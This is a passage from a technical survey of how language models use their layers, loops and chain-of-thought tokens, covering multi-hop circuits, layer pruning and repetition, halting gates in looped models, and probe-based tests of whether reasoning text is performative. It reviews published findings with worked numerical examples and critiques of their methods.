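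*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* controls difficulty more carefully. It uses short family stories that require the model to combine two to ten relationships, and the answer is always one token. For instance, if Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Since the model can't write out any steps, a longer story requires more work before it produces that token.

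In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories. In several larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories. This supports adaptive use of depth, but the evidence comes only from the logit lens.

The causal test changed one relationship in a story, such as "brother" to "father", so that the model gave a different answer. It then restored the original state of one token at one layer. If restoring the changed word's state brings back the original answer, either the information about that word hasn't yet spread to later tokens, or later layers can still copy it from there to the last token. If restoring the last token's state brings back the original answer, the information has already reached that token. In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at earlier layers.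 It also reached the last token earlier on average, but not in stories with more varied relationships. The test used about 30 stories per setting, including ones the model originally answered wrong, as long as changing the relationship changed its answer.

Fine-tuning made the effect clearer. GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on 1,000 stories started mixing information in earlier layers and finished in later ones when the chains were longer. A depth score could miss this because it is an average layer number. If the work spreads from layers 10–20 to layers 5–25, the average stays at 15 even though the range doubles.

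The models that used the most depth had all their weights updated in training. They lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those they were trained on. Models in which only small additions to the attention weights were trained used less depth, but they kept their language ability and handled longer stories. A general model may therefore be able to use more layers for a hard problem, but it also needs those layers for other things.

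Experiments by Csordás and colleagues also suggest that training matters. Small models trained from scratch on arithmetic all used more depth for later steps. The effect was strongest in MoEUT, which repeats shared layers, especially when it was trained to predict only the answers and not the questions. These findings about depth come from inspecting four examples by hand. On longer multiplication and division problems, training to predict only the answers raised MoEUT's accuracy from 36% to 63% and an ordinary transformer's from 41% to 48%. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of problems raised its depth score, but individual examples showed little real change.

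### Circuits that use several layers in order

A circuit is a group of model parts that together perform a task. Studies of two-step questions have found circuits that look much more like sequential reasoning than the averages suggest. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model first has to identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports that early layers identify Lennon at the song title's position, middle layers pass information to the last token, and later layers identify Ono.

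If the first step finishes too late, the layers that could do the second may already have run. One test of this was to copy a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, giving it another pass through the layers in between. This could correct up to 66% of wrong answers. That figure is an upper bound, because it depends on choosing the best pair of layers for each question, and some of the corrections may be luck. Still, the result suggests that the order of the layers limits what a model can do with facts it has already learned.

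*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports an even clearer order in models trained on questions with up to four hops. Interventions showed that shallower layers handled the earlier hops and deeper layers the later ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports evidence of the same order on two-hop questions. The intermediate answer had become readable by layer 5, and the final answer became more likely in later layers.

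Other pretrained models follow this order less closely. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) decoded the last token's states in GPT-J on questions that the model answered correctly. On two-hop questions, the intermediate answer appeared at layer 7.8 on average and the final answer at layer 8.4. On three-hop questions, the final answer appeared at layer 5.1, before the two intermediate answers at layers 9.9 and 10.8. GPT-J may have recalled some answers directly from the wording of the question, or the decoding may have missed earlier intermediate answers.

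The circuits are consistent with the main skipping results, since Csordás and colleagues also found pairs of layers, sometimes far apart, in which the later layer directly used the earlier one's contribution. The disagreement is about how often models chain whole sub-results, and whether they use more layers to do so when the problem is harder. Evidence suggests that pretrained models chain sub-results for some short sequences of facts, but not reliably for longer ones.

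### Removing layers permanently

Skipping one layer doesn't show how many layers a model could do without. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of consecutive layers. For each block size, they chose the block whose input and output pointed in the most similar direction, deleted it, and joined the layers on either side. They then "healed" the model with a small amount of further training.

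In one study, Llama-2-70B kept nearly all of its MMLU accuracy until about half of its layers were removed, after which its accuracy dropped to chance. The limit was around 35% of layers for Mistral 7B and 20% for the Qwen models. However, scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell as soon as any layers were removed, and loss on ordinary text rose steadily. These results are reasons for caution about the conclusion many people drew from the study, that deep layers are largely redundant.

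Newer work confirms that multiple-choice tests make layers look more dispensable than they are. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on the original models' own answers. The best Llama version kept about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks where it had to write out a solution or a summary.

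They then made the test easier for the pruned models by retraining all their weights on GSM8K problems. Llama's accuracy on new GSM8K problems had fallen from 79.3% to 0.9% after pruning, and retraining raised it to at most 51.5%. Qwen's fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Even much more training may not restore full accuracy. Minitron, a Llama model with half its layers removed, reached only about half of its original GSM8K score after roughly 94 billion tokens of recovery training and some further fine-tuning.

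Shrestha and colleagues also removed layers one at a time to see what went wrong. Some removals made the text repetitive, but others damaged arithmetic or the matching of parentheses in code while the text stayed fluent. To test arithmetic separately from writing, they posed 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of each answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still sharply reduced accuracy.

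Removing layers harms factual recall less than math. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025), removing the most important single layer cut math scores by 60–80% and trivia scores by 10–30%. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), multiple-choice math was sensitive to removals across more of the network than sentence completion was, though the drops were at most about 8 points.

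Removal studies show that the layers matter for math, but they can't establish whether this is because math needs more serial steps than recall. Deleting a layer removes its weights as well as a serial step, and those weights may contain a skill, such as adding digits, that no other layer has.

### Repeating layers in a finished model

Repeating layers avoids this problem, because the model keeps all its weights. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated a block of middle layers in finished models with no further training. Simply running the block again usually made the model worse. With six passes, average accuracy over 16 tasks fell by 17.7 points, to 37.9%.

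They argue that the layers after the block expect the state that one pass produces, so a repeated block should approach the same end point in smaller steps. If g is the block and K is the number of steps, each step is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (g(xₖ) − xₖ)/K

For example, suppose a block adds 4 to a state of 10, 4.5 to a state of 12 and 5 to a state of 14. One normal pass gives 14, and two full passes give 19. Two half-steps add 2 and then 2.25, which gives 14.25. Chen and colleagues then blend the result with the output of one normal pass, to keep it even closer to the inputs the later layers were trained on.

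This raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score by 2.6 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 2.0 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The GPQA gain is only nine more correct answers out of 448. Of 45 model-benchmark pairs, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 barely changed and 6 got worse. The largest gains come from using the best setting for each model family. When Chen and colleagues fixed the settings in advance for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points on eight benchmarks.

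The repeated block also has to be small. In a 28-layer model, repeating four middle layers raised average accuracy by 0.55 points, repeating six lowered it by 0.82, and repeating all 28 lowered it by 27.7.

*There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) tested the method on Qwen3-8B. With 25% more computation per token, the model's GSM8K score rose from 89.4% to 91.4% and its MATH-500 score from 76.0% to 76.6%. Neither gain was statistically significant, and training the model to use the same loop did not help. Sukthanker and Cameron also point out that taking small steps towards the same end point makes the original update finer but adds no real depth. The small gains are therefore weak evidence of whether these models would benefit from more sequential steps.

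Larger gains may be possible if each question gets its own arrangement of layers. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, searched for sequences that skip some layers of a frozen model and repeat others, and found some that corrected wrong answers, sometimes with fewer layers in total. But *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) notes that this search had access to the right answer. With enough sequences, some will produce the right answer by chance, so a fair test requires choosing the sequence without access to the answer.

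### Why an effect can be too large or too small

An intervention can exaggerate a layer's importance by giving the next layer input unlike any it received in training. The next layer can then fail even if the missing computation was unimportant. This effect can be large. When Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers except the last, accuracy quickly fell towards chance, but a little further training on ordinary web text restored most of it. That amount of training is unlikely to have replaced everything the deleted layers had learned, and Gromov and colleagues conclude that it mainly repaired the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap.

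An average state can also be unfamiliar to the model, because it may not resemble any of the real states that went into it. A state from a similar prompt is usually a less disruptive replacement. If both replacements change the answer, an unfamiliar input is less likely to be the cause. The heavy noise that made carry loops write nonsense is an extreme example of unfamiliar input.

Other layers can also hide a layer's importance by making up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another often compensated, even in models trained without randomly disabling parts. Some of this repair is automatic, because removing a contribution often shortens the residual stream and the final normalization then scales up what is left. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that, for attention heads with large direct effects,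 this rescaling can make up for around 30% of the effect on average. A small change after one removal therefore doesn't prove that the layer did nothing in the normal run. Removing groups of layers helps find such backups, but it also creates more unfamiliar states.

Averages can hide deep computations on a few tokens, as they can with decision iterations. Taking the maximum, as Csordás and colleagues did, avoids this problem only if the sample includes such a token, and ten problems may not. The maximum can also come from a single unusual token. It is better to report the distribution of effects and to use problems with a known number of steps.

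## Let the model stop early

A loop or layer may be necessary for only a few tokens. Investigators can test for this with early exit, which engineers developed to save computing time. A rule decides when to stop computing for each token or question. If it stops after three of four loops and quality stays the same, the fourth loop was unnecessary for those inputs under that rule. A rule that saves no computation is weaker evidence that the extra steps were needed, because it may be too crude to detect unnecessary ones.

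### How a halting gate works

After each loop t, a halting gate reads a token's state hₜ and outputs λₜ, the probability of stopping there if the token hasn't stopped already. In Ouro, the gate is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, passed through a logistic function σ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

λₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

The probability of stopping at exactly loop t is then

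pₜ = λₜ(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₜ₋₁)

and the last loop gets whatever probability is left. At inference, the model adds up p₁, p₂ and so on, and stops at the first loop where the total reaches a threshold q.

Suppose a model has three loops, and the gate outputs 0.2 after the first and 0.5 after the second.

| Loop | λ | Probability of stopping here | Running total | Probability of the correct token | Prediction loss |
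| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% | 0.598 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.6 | 93% | 0.073 |
| 3 | none | 0.4 | 1.0 | 95% | 0.051 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the token stops after loop 2. With a threshold of 0.9, it runs all three loops, even though the average of the stopping distribution is 2.2.

In training, Zhu and colleagues used the same probabilities to weight the prediction loss ℓₜ after each loop, and added a reward for spreading the probability out:

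L = Σ pₜℓₜ − βH(p), where H(p) = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

In the example, the weighted loss is 0.169 and H is 1.055. With β at 0.05, the value used in most of Ouro's training, L is 0.116. Without the reward, the gate tends to end up always choosing the last loop, because later loops usually predict slightly better and training moves probability towards them. Those loops then receive more of the training signal, improve further and gain still more probability. The reward has the same effect as a penalty for departing from a uniform prior, in which every loop is equally likely to be the last.

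This loss does not penalize computation. In the example, moving all the probability from loop 2 to loop 3 would lower the weighted loss, even though loop 3 raises the correct token's probability by only two percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues therefore added a second stage that froze the model and trained only the gate. The target probability of continuing was σ(50(I − 0.005)), where I is the drop in loss from one more loop, or zero if the loss rose. Loop 3 in the example lowers the loss by 0.021, which gives a target of 0.69. But even a loop with no improvement gets a target of 0.44, so a gate that matched its targets perfectly would never give more than a 56% chance of stopping at any one loop. This may partly explain why Ouro's gate stops the model so late.

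### Rules that need no training

Other rules use only the model's predictions and states. A confidence rule stops the model when the top token's probability, or its lead over the second token, is large enough. A convergence rule stops it when another loop barely changes the prediction or the state. For example, Geiping and colleagues stopped Huginn when the KL divergence between successive predictions fell below 0.0005.

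In the three-loop example, a confidence rule with a 90% threshold stops after loop 2. If there are only two candidate tokens, the KL divergence is 0.358 between the first two predictions and 0.003 between the last two. A convergence rule with a threshold of 0.01 would therefore run all three loops, saving no compute. A convergence rule always needs one more loop after the prediction settles, to check that it has stopped changing. That extra loop is a small share of the compute in a model with 32 loops but a large share in a model with four.

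### Is the gate at fault, or the training?

The gate also affects the model's training, so early exit can work badly for two reasons. The gate may stop at the wrong loop, or training may have left no good early loop to stop at. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, separated these causes with a task of known difficulty. Small models with up to six loops evaluated arithmetic expressions of up to ten operations, modulo 23, and had to answer immediately.

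Some models had a gate during training. Others were trained with a fixed weight on the loss after each loop, the same for every input, so they learned no stopping rule. These weights were either equal or larger for earlier loops (30% on the first, 21% on the second and so on). After training, the researchers added simple stopping rules to the models without gates and measured the average number of loops needed to reach a given accuracy.

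| Training | Stopping rule | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed equal weights | same depth for all | 4.50 | 6.00 | not reached |
| Fixed equal weights | lead of top answer | 2.19 | 2.66 | not reached |
| Fixed early weights | same depth for all | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Fixed early weights | lead of top answer | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Linear gate, equal prior | gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | not reached |
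| Two-layer gate, equal prior | gate | 4.30 | not reached | not reached |
| Linear gate, early prior | gate | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| Two-layer gate, early prior | gate | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |

The gates learned to give harder expressions more loops, but the states they stopped at were often inaccurate. To confirm that the states were the problem, Popescu and colleagues froze finished models and trained new gates on their states. The new gates came close to full accuracy with far fewer loops in models trained with fixed weights, but did no better than the old gates in models trained jointly with a gate. This is good evidence that the joint training caused the problem, at least in these small models.

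The simple rules worked because the models' uncertainty tracked difficulty. At nearly every loop, predictions were less certain for expressions with more operations. Movement of the state tracked difficulty less reliably, with an average rank correlation of 0.35 under equal weights and 0.69 under early weights. On a second task, deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, nearly all the methods reached about 99% accuracy. The confidence rules used 1.2 to 1.3 loops, and the gates used 1.4 to 2.4.

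The same network needed from 1.4 to 4.5 loops to reach 95% accuracy on the same arithmetic, depending on its training and stopping rule. The number of loops a model uses is therefore a poor measure of how many the task requires.

### Ouro's gate against simple rules

Popescu and colleagues then compared the gates in the released Ouro models with the best simple rule for each benchmark. They chose the thresholds on separate questions. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of loops, out of four.

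| Benchmark | 1.4B, gate | 1.4B, simple rule | 2.6B, gate | 2.6B, simple rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 67.6%, 3.75 | 67.3%, 3.86 | 74.4%, 3.33 | 74.7%, 3.30 |
| ARC-Easy | 82.9%, 2.72 | 83.2%, 2.69 | 87.2%, 3.68 | 87.2%, 3.92 |
| ARC-Challenge | 59.8%, 2.65 | 59.5%, 3.12 | 66.6%, 3.38 | 65.8%, 2.90 |
| OpenBookQA | 42.8%, 3.13 | 41.6%, 2.95 | 43.4%, 3.78 | 41.6%, 2.63 |
| HellaSwag | 72.8%, 3.94 | 72.9%, 3.13 | 77.5%, 2.93 | 77.6%, 3.69 |
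| CommonsenseQA | 74.7%, 3.43 | 74.9%, 3.93 | 81.1%, 2.49 | 80.5%, 2.37 |

The simple rule was more accurate with fewer loops in three of the twelve comparisons. The gate was at least as accurate with fewer loops in three others. In the remaining six, one method was more accurate and the other used fewer loops. The two methods were much more evenly matched here than on arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues found their gate better than a rule based on movement of the state at every average depth on MMLU, though usually by only one or two points.

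Which halting method saves the most loops can depend on how the threshold is chosen. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) reports a pre-registered comparison between Ouro 1.4B's own gate and a small classifier trained to predict whether the answer would stay the same. When the only requirement was that accuracy on the development questions fall by no more than one point, the gate saved 35.9% of the loops on three test benchmarks and the classifier saved 33.7%, but most of these settings lost more than a point on the test questions. When the upper end of the estimated loss also had to be below one point, the classifier saved 23.9%, an untrained rule based on KL divergence saved 23.8%, and the gate saved 18.6%.

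Under the best rules, about one loop in four was unnecessary on these benchmarks. The classifier did worse on unfamiliar questions. On Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, it stopped after loop 2 on 1,785 of 1,930 questions and lost 3.26 points. Pagadala calculated all these savings from runs that used every loop. Ouro's released code also runs all four loops before it selects a state, so its gate saves no computation.

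### Stopping each token separately

Tokens settle at different depths, so deciding when to stop each one separately could save more loops than making one decision per question. In the small re-read loop that Logan studied, a KL rule applied to each token matched the quality of eight loops with an average of 4.94 loops, a saving of 38%. Spaces stopped after 3.58 loops on average, numerals after 3.81, punctuation after 4.16 and words after 4.25. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, numerals took the longest, perhaps because those stories contain simple sums.

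Most of this saving doesn't depend on giving different tokens different numbers of loops. When every token got eight loops, the loss was 3.189, and with five it was 3.199. Logan's rule had a loss of 3.192 at an average of five loops, so it recovered only part of an already small difference. "Equal quality" here seems to allow a difference of about 0.003. The rule had a clearer advantage at an average of three loops, where its loss was 3.231, compared with 3.272 for uniform depth.

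Logan also trained a router, a linear classifier that predicted from a token's state whether its top token would still change. The training labels came from running the same model for many loops and recording changes in the top token. The router needed 7.99 loops on average to match the quality of eight. Logan's explanation is that the KL rule measures how the prediction is changing, while the router uses only a single state. The labels may also have been unsuitable because they left out the top token's probability, which also affects the loss.

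### Why gates stop late

A model can stop late because of how its gate was trained and where the threshold was set, whether or not the token needed the extra loops. Ouro's uniform prior over four loops has an average of 2.5 loops. But if a gate matched that prior exactly, its cumulative exit probability would be 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% after successive loops, so with a 90% threshold every token would run all four.

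Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, found the same gap in models they trained with up to eight loops. One set of models learned to predict from a blend of all eight states, weighted by the gate's probabilities. Their gates predicted an average of 3.6 to 3.8 loops, but with a 90% threshold, tokens ran 7.6 to 7.9 loops because most had more than a tenth of their probability on the last loop. Lower thresholds hurt quality badly because the models had never learned to predict from the first few states alone.

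Scoring each loop separately, as Ouro's training does, made single states usable but didn't make tokens stop early. Even with a 5% threshold, tokens went through more than six of the eight loops. The prior in these experiments already favored early loops, with an average of about three, but the penalty for departing from it was too weak. With a penalty ten times as strong and a 30% threshold, tokens stopped after about three loops, and their predictions were better than those of a model without a gate running the same number of loops. In this case, the stronger penalty both made the early loops useful and led the gate to stop at them.

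### Skipped steps leave gaps for later tokens

At each depth, attention reads a key and a value for every earlier token. The model computed these two vectors at that same depth and stored them in a cache. If a token stops after loop 2, the cache has no entries for it at loops 3 and 4, so those entries will be missing when a later token runs all four loops.

This problem first arose with early exit in ordinary transformers. In CALM (2022), a token can exit when its prediction has high confidence, when its state stops changing, or when a trained classifier signals an exit. CALM fills in the missing states by copying the token's last state to the skipped layers. LayerSkip (2024) drafts tokens with the early layers and checks them with the full model. This keeps the output exact, but every layer eventually runs. According to Logan's review of more recent work, TIDE (2026) lets 98–99% of tokens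 exit early but runs less than 10% faster, and DREX (2025), a system for serving early-exit models in batches, recovers 2–12% in throughput.

The speedup from stopping early is limited partly because a batch has to wait for its slowest token. In a 370-million-parameter model, Wu and colleagues found that tokens stopped after 2.8 loops on average, but a batch of 32 sequences ran for 4.4. A small speedup is therefore weak evidence that the skipped steps were useful.

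Missing cache entries affect quality as well as speed. Compared with a model without a gate, the same model's prediction error was 0.022 bits per byte lower with complete caches, but 0.035 higher with the missing entries left out. Reusing each token's last computed key and value restored nearly all of the advantage, but a similar repair didn't help Ouro when tokens stopped very early.

Zhu and colleagues found a much larger effect when Ouro wrote solutions to GSM8K problems. Keeping only the first loop's keys and values reduced accuracy from 78.92% to 18.73%, while keeping only the last loop's left it almost unchanged at 78.85%. Some of the drop probably comes from giving later loops unfamiliar input. Even so, a loop that doesn't change its own token's prediction may be preparing information that later tokens need. Early exit should therefore be tested on text the model generates, with the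 skipped loops' keys and values missing. Pagadala cites an engineering test of this kind, in which Ouro 1.4B used about 55% of its loops on GSM8K and lost 7.35 points.

### What the average conceals

Even when a model averages two or three loops per token, many tokens may need four. Wu and colleagues set the threshold of Ouro 2.6B's gate to 5%, which stopped tokens after an average of 2.44 loops. They measured the prediction loss that each group of tokens would have had after every loop.

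| Gate stopped at | Share of tokens | Loss after loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loop 1 | 18.5% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Loop 2 | 30.6% | 4.02 | 2.35 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| Loop 3 | 38.8% | 7.21 | 4.94 | 3.38 | 3.33 |
| Loop 4 | 12.1% | 8.34 | 7.40 | 5.08 | 3.94 |

For the first group, three loops did almost nothing. For the last group, the fourth loop lowered the loss by 1.14, which roughly triples the probability of the correct token. The gate distinguished these groups well, even though it stops far too late at ordinary thresholds. Assigning the same average depth without regard to token difficulty raised the error by 0.30 bits per byte.

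The benefit of choosing which tokens get more loops was much smaller in the models that Wu and colleagues trained themselves. When they kept the gate's loop counts but assigned them to tokens at random, one of these models lost only 0.008 bits per byte, about two-fifths of its lead over the model without a gate. Most of the lead came from predicting well at every shallow depth. A study of early exit should include a run that uses the average depth for every token, because otherwise a model that simply has too many loops can look like one that adapts to difficulty.

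### Idle steps that nobody could have predicted

Popescu and colleagues include in their Ouro plots an oracle that stops at the first loop where the answer is correct, as an upper limit on what a stopping rule could achieve. The oracle greatly overestimates wasted computation, because it uses the correct answer to decide when to stop and so can stop on a lucky guess. Suppose a model guesses at random, independently after each of four loops, on a question with four options. Its real accuracy is 25%, but at least one of the four guesses will be right 68% of the time, so the oracle would score 68% and count the loops after each lucky guess as waste.

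Using the decision iteration avoids this problem, but it still depends on loops that haven't run when the model has to decide whether to stop. In the three-loop example, the correct token was already on top after loop 1, with a probability of 55%, and the next two loops didn't change the answer. But if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, its top token is wrong 45% of the time when it is this unsure. Stopping after loop 1 would therefore have been a bad rule, even though it would have worked on this token.

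Pagadala's development data show how hard it can be to predict whether Ouro's answer will still change. Given one case in which it would and one in which it wouldn't, the classifier ranked them correctly about 69% of the time and Ouro's gate about 60%. Guessing would give 50%. Another classifier might be more accurate, and the arithmetic models show that training can make the right stopping point much easier to recognize. The failure of one rule therefore doesn't prove that the right stopping point was unpredictable.

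Suppose a fourth loop corrects 3 of every 100 answers and leaves the other 97 unchanged. In hindsight, the loop was unnecessary for those 97, but if no available signal distinguishes them from the 3, the model has to run it on all 100 to get the corrections. An investigator should report the share of steps that were unnecessary in hindsight and the share that a rule can skip on new questions without losing accuracy.

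## Test whether a long chain of thought does work

A chain of thought can contribute nothing to the answer, just as a loop can. It is easier to test than a loop in one respect, because an investigator can cut, edit or replace the text without touching the model's internals. But it is also easier to misread, because the text may describe reasoning that didn't produce the answer.

### Five tests

1. Force an answer. Save a complete chain of thought, cut it at successive points, and make the model answer at once each time. This is forced answering.
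2. Train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its hidden states (the vectors in the residual stream) at each point.
3. Give the text up to the same point to another language model, and ask which answer, if any, the text has settled on.
4. Alter or delete some steps, let the model continue, and see whether the final answer changes.
5. Replace the whole chain with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots.

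| Result | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced answers match the final answer from the start | the later text is idle on this question | the later text corrects rare mistakes |
| The probe finds the answer long before the text reader does | the reasoning is performative: the model writes it after its internals settle the answer | the probe detects a guess, or works out the answer itself |
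| The answer survives a deleted or altered step | the step is idle | the model redoes the step later |
| An altered step changes the answer to match | later text builds on that step | the model copies the stated result without reasoning from it |
| Filler works as well as the reasoning | the content of the text isn't needed | the question needs no extra computation at all |

### Recall questions and hard questions

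In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the first three tests on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU) and GPQA-Diamond (a hard subset of GPQA). They trained the probes on MMLU-Redux, then tested them on 528 other MMLU-Redux questions and 157 GPQA-Diamond questions. The text reader was Gemini 2.5 Flash. They told it not to solve the question itself, and to answer "N/A" until the text leaned towards an option.

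On R1's chains of thought on MMLU-Redux, probes that read a single token's state averaged 31.9% accuracy, barely above chance. Probes that used attention to combine the states of all tokens so far reached 88.0%. The answer was therefore present in the chain's states, but not at every token.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, probes and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while the text reader reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. To quantify this contrast, the team measured how quickly each method's accuracy rose along the chain and calculated the difference between the text reader's rate and each of the other two.

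| Model and questions | Probe and text reader | Forced answering and text reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means that each stretch of text moved the reader about as far toward the answer as it moved the model. R1's value differs sharply between the easy and hard questions, but GPT-OSS's value on the hard questions is still about half its value on the easy ones. Because the measure compares rates, it would be zero even if the reader stayed equally far behind the probe throughout.

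Whether reasoning is performative seems to depend on how hard the question is for the model. On MMLU-Redux questions, probes could predict R1's answer early in its reasoning. On the same questions, probes of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of its reasoning.

When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in one option was over 90% from the start and did not change.

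Boppana and colleagues also counted the moments when a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. In 215 of 522 R1 chains on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These chains had 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. The abstract says these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, which is too strong for a roughly twofold difference. Shifts in the probe's confidence did not consistently come before or after changes of course in the text.

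### An early answer may be a guess

Checking can help even when a model often has the right answer early. As with an extra loop, it may leave most answers unchanged but correct a few. In one of R1's chains, about the output of a Python 3 program, the probe became 90% confident in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. The difference between the versions came up in the text at step 38, and both the text and the probe switched to the correct answer.

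Boppana and colleagues tested how much the later text contributed by stopping R1 once the probe was confident enough. With a 95% threshold on MMLU-Redux, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. With an 80% threshold on GPQA-Diamond, it saved 50% and also kept 97%. The skipped text therefore added little to accuracy on the easy questions. Much of the text on the hard questions also added little, even though the earlier comparison makes it look like genuine reasoning.

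The probe might work out the answer itself by combining what the model knows about each option, rather than only reading an answer the model has already worked out. As a check, the team trained a probe on random labels, and it performed at chance. But any probe trained on random labels should perform at chance on new questions, so this doesn't rule out computation by the real probe. Forced answering is better evidence because the model has to produce the answer itself. However, it can underestimate what the model has worked out, since a sudden cut is unfamiliar to the model. In the smaller models trained on R1's outputs, forced answering did worse than the probe, so a failed forced answer doesn't prove that the model lacked the information.

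Some measures of idle text start counting where an answer first appears. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that in five models, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the first step at which a trial answer matched the final one. This can overstate the idle share, because the first match may be a lucky guess that the model abandons and later returns to. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) marks the first sentence at which a checker can verify a correct answer, but doesn't assume that everything after it is redundant. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) finds the shortest tested prefix with the highest accuracy, then measures how many tokens the model adds after it and how much accuracy changes. The highest of many noisy measurements tends to be partly luck, so this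 method can make useless text after the prefix look harmful.

### Does accuracy fall when models think for longer?

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that many studies find accuracy first rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested this with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens on 60 problems from AIME, a high-school math competition. They added the word "Wait" when a model tried to finish early, and made it answer when it reached the budget.

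| Token budget | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

The gains clearly shrink, but the evidence for harm is weak. R1-32B's drop at the end is about half a problem out of 60. The study also reports that changes from right to wrong outnumber changes from wrong to right beyond about 7,000 tokens, but these counts can't be correct as described. Each count is supposed to cover all changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so starting later can't increase it. Yet the right-to-wrong count rises from 31 when starting at 1,000 tokens to 83 when starting at 16,000.

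Accuracy also fell with length in chains that had no added "Wait". However, harder problems tend to produce longer chains. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show how this can make accuracy fall with length even if no answer gets worse. Suppose four chains are running and three have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the chains still running falls from 75% to 50%.

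They separate the two causes by following the same chains from one budget to the next:

change in accuracy among running chains = change in those chains' answers + effect of other chains finishing

They forced an answer every 512 tokens on problems from MATH-500 and added up the changes between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. These are three of the six models they tested:

| Model | Total change | Change in answers | Effect of chains finishing |
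| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 points | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −4.4 points | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −9.3 points | +16.6 | −25.9 |

In all three, the chains that kept going improved, and the curve fell only because successful chains had finished. When the researchers extended the 1.5B model's budget to 16,384 tokens, the estimated change in answers from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens was still positive, at 7.9 points, but the uncertainty range included zero. Their explanation for the falling curve doesn't apply to the AIME table, which includes every problem at every budget. The added "Wait" might explain the small drop there, since it makes models continue when they would have stopped.

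Models sometimes reach a correct answer and then lose it. Zhou, Rong and Lin took 379 points at which the 1.5B model had a correct answer and sampled four new continuations from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. All four continuations kept the answer at 348 of the 379 points, and most of the losses came from a few problems.

Even stopping each chain at its best point, chosen using the correct answers, would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the 1.5B model and 2.5 points for the 7B model, or two chains in each case. It would also have saved 39% of the tokens. In these small models, then, overlong reasoning wastes many tokens but rarely ruins an answer.

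### Change or delete the text

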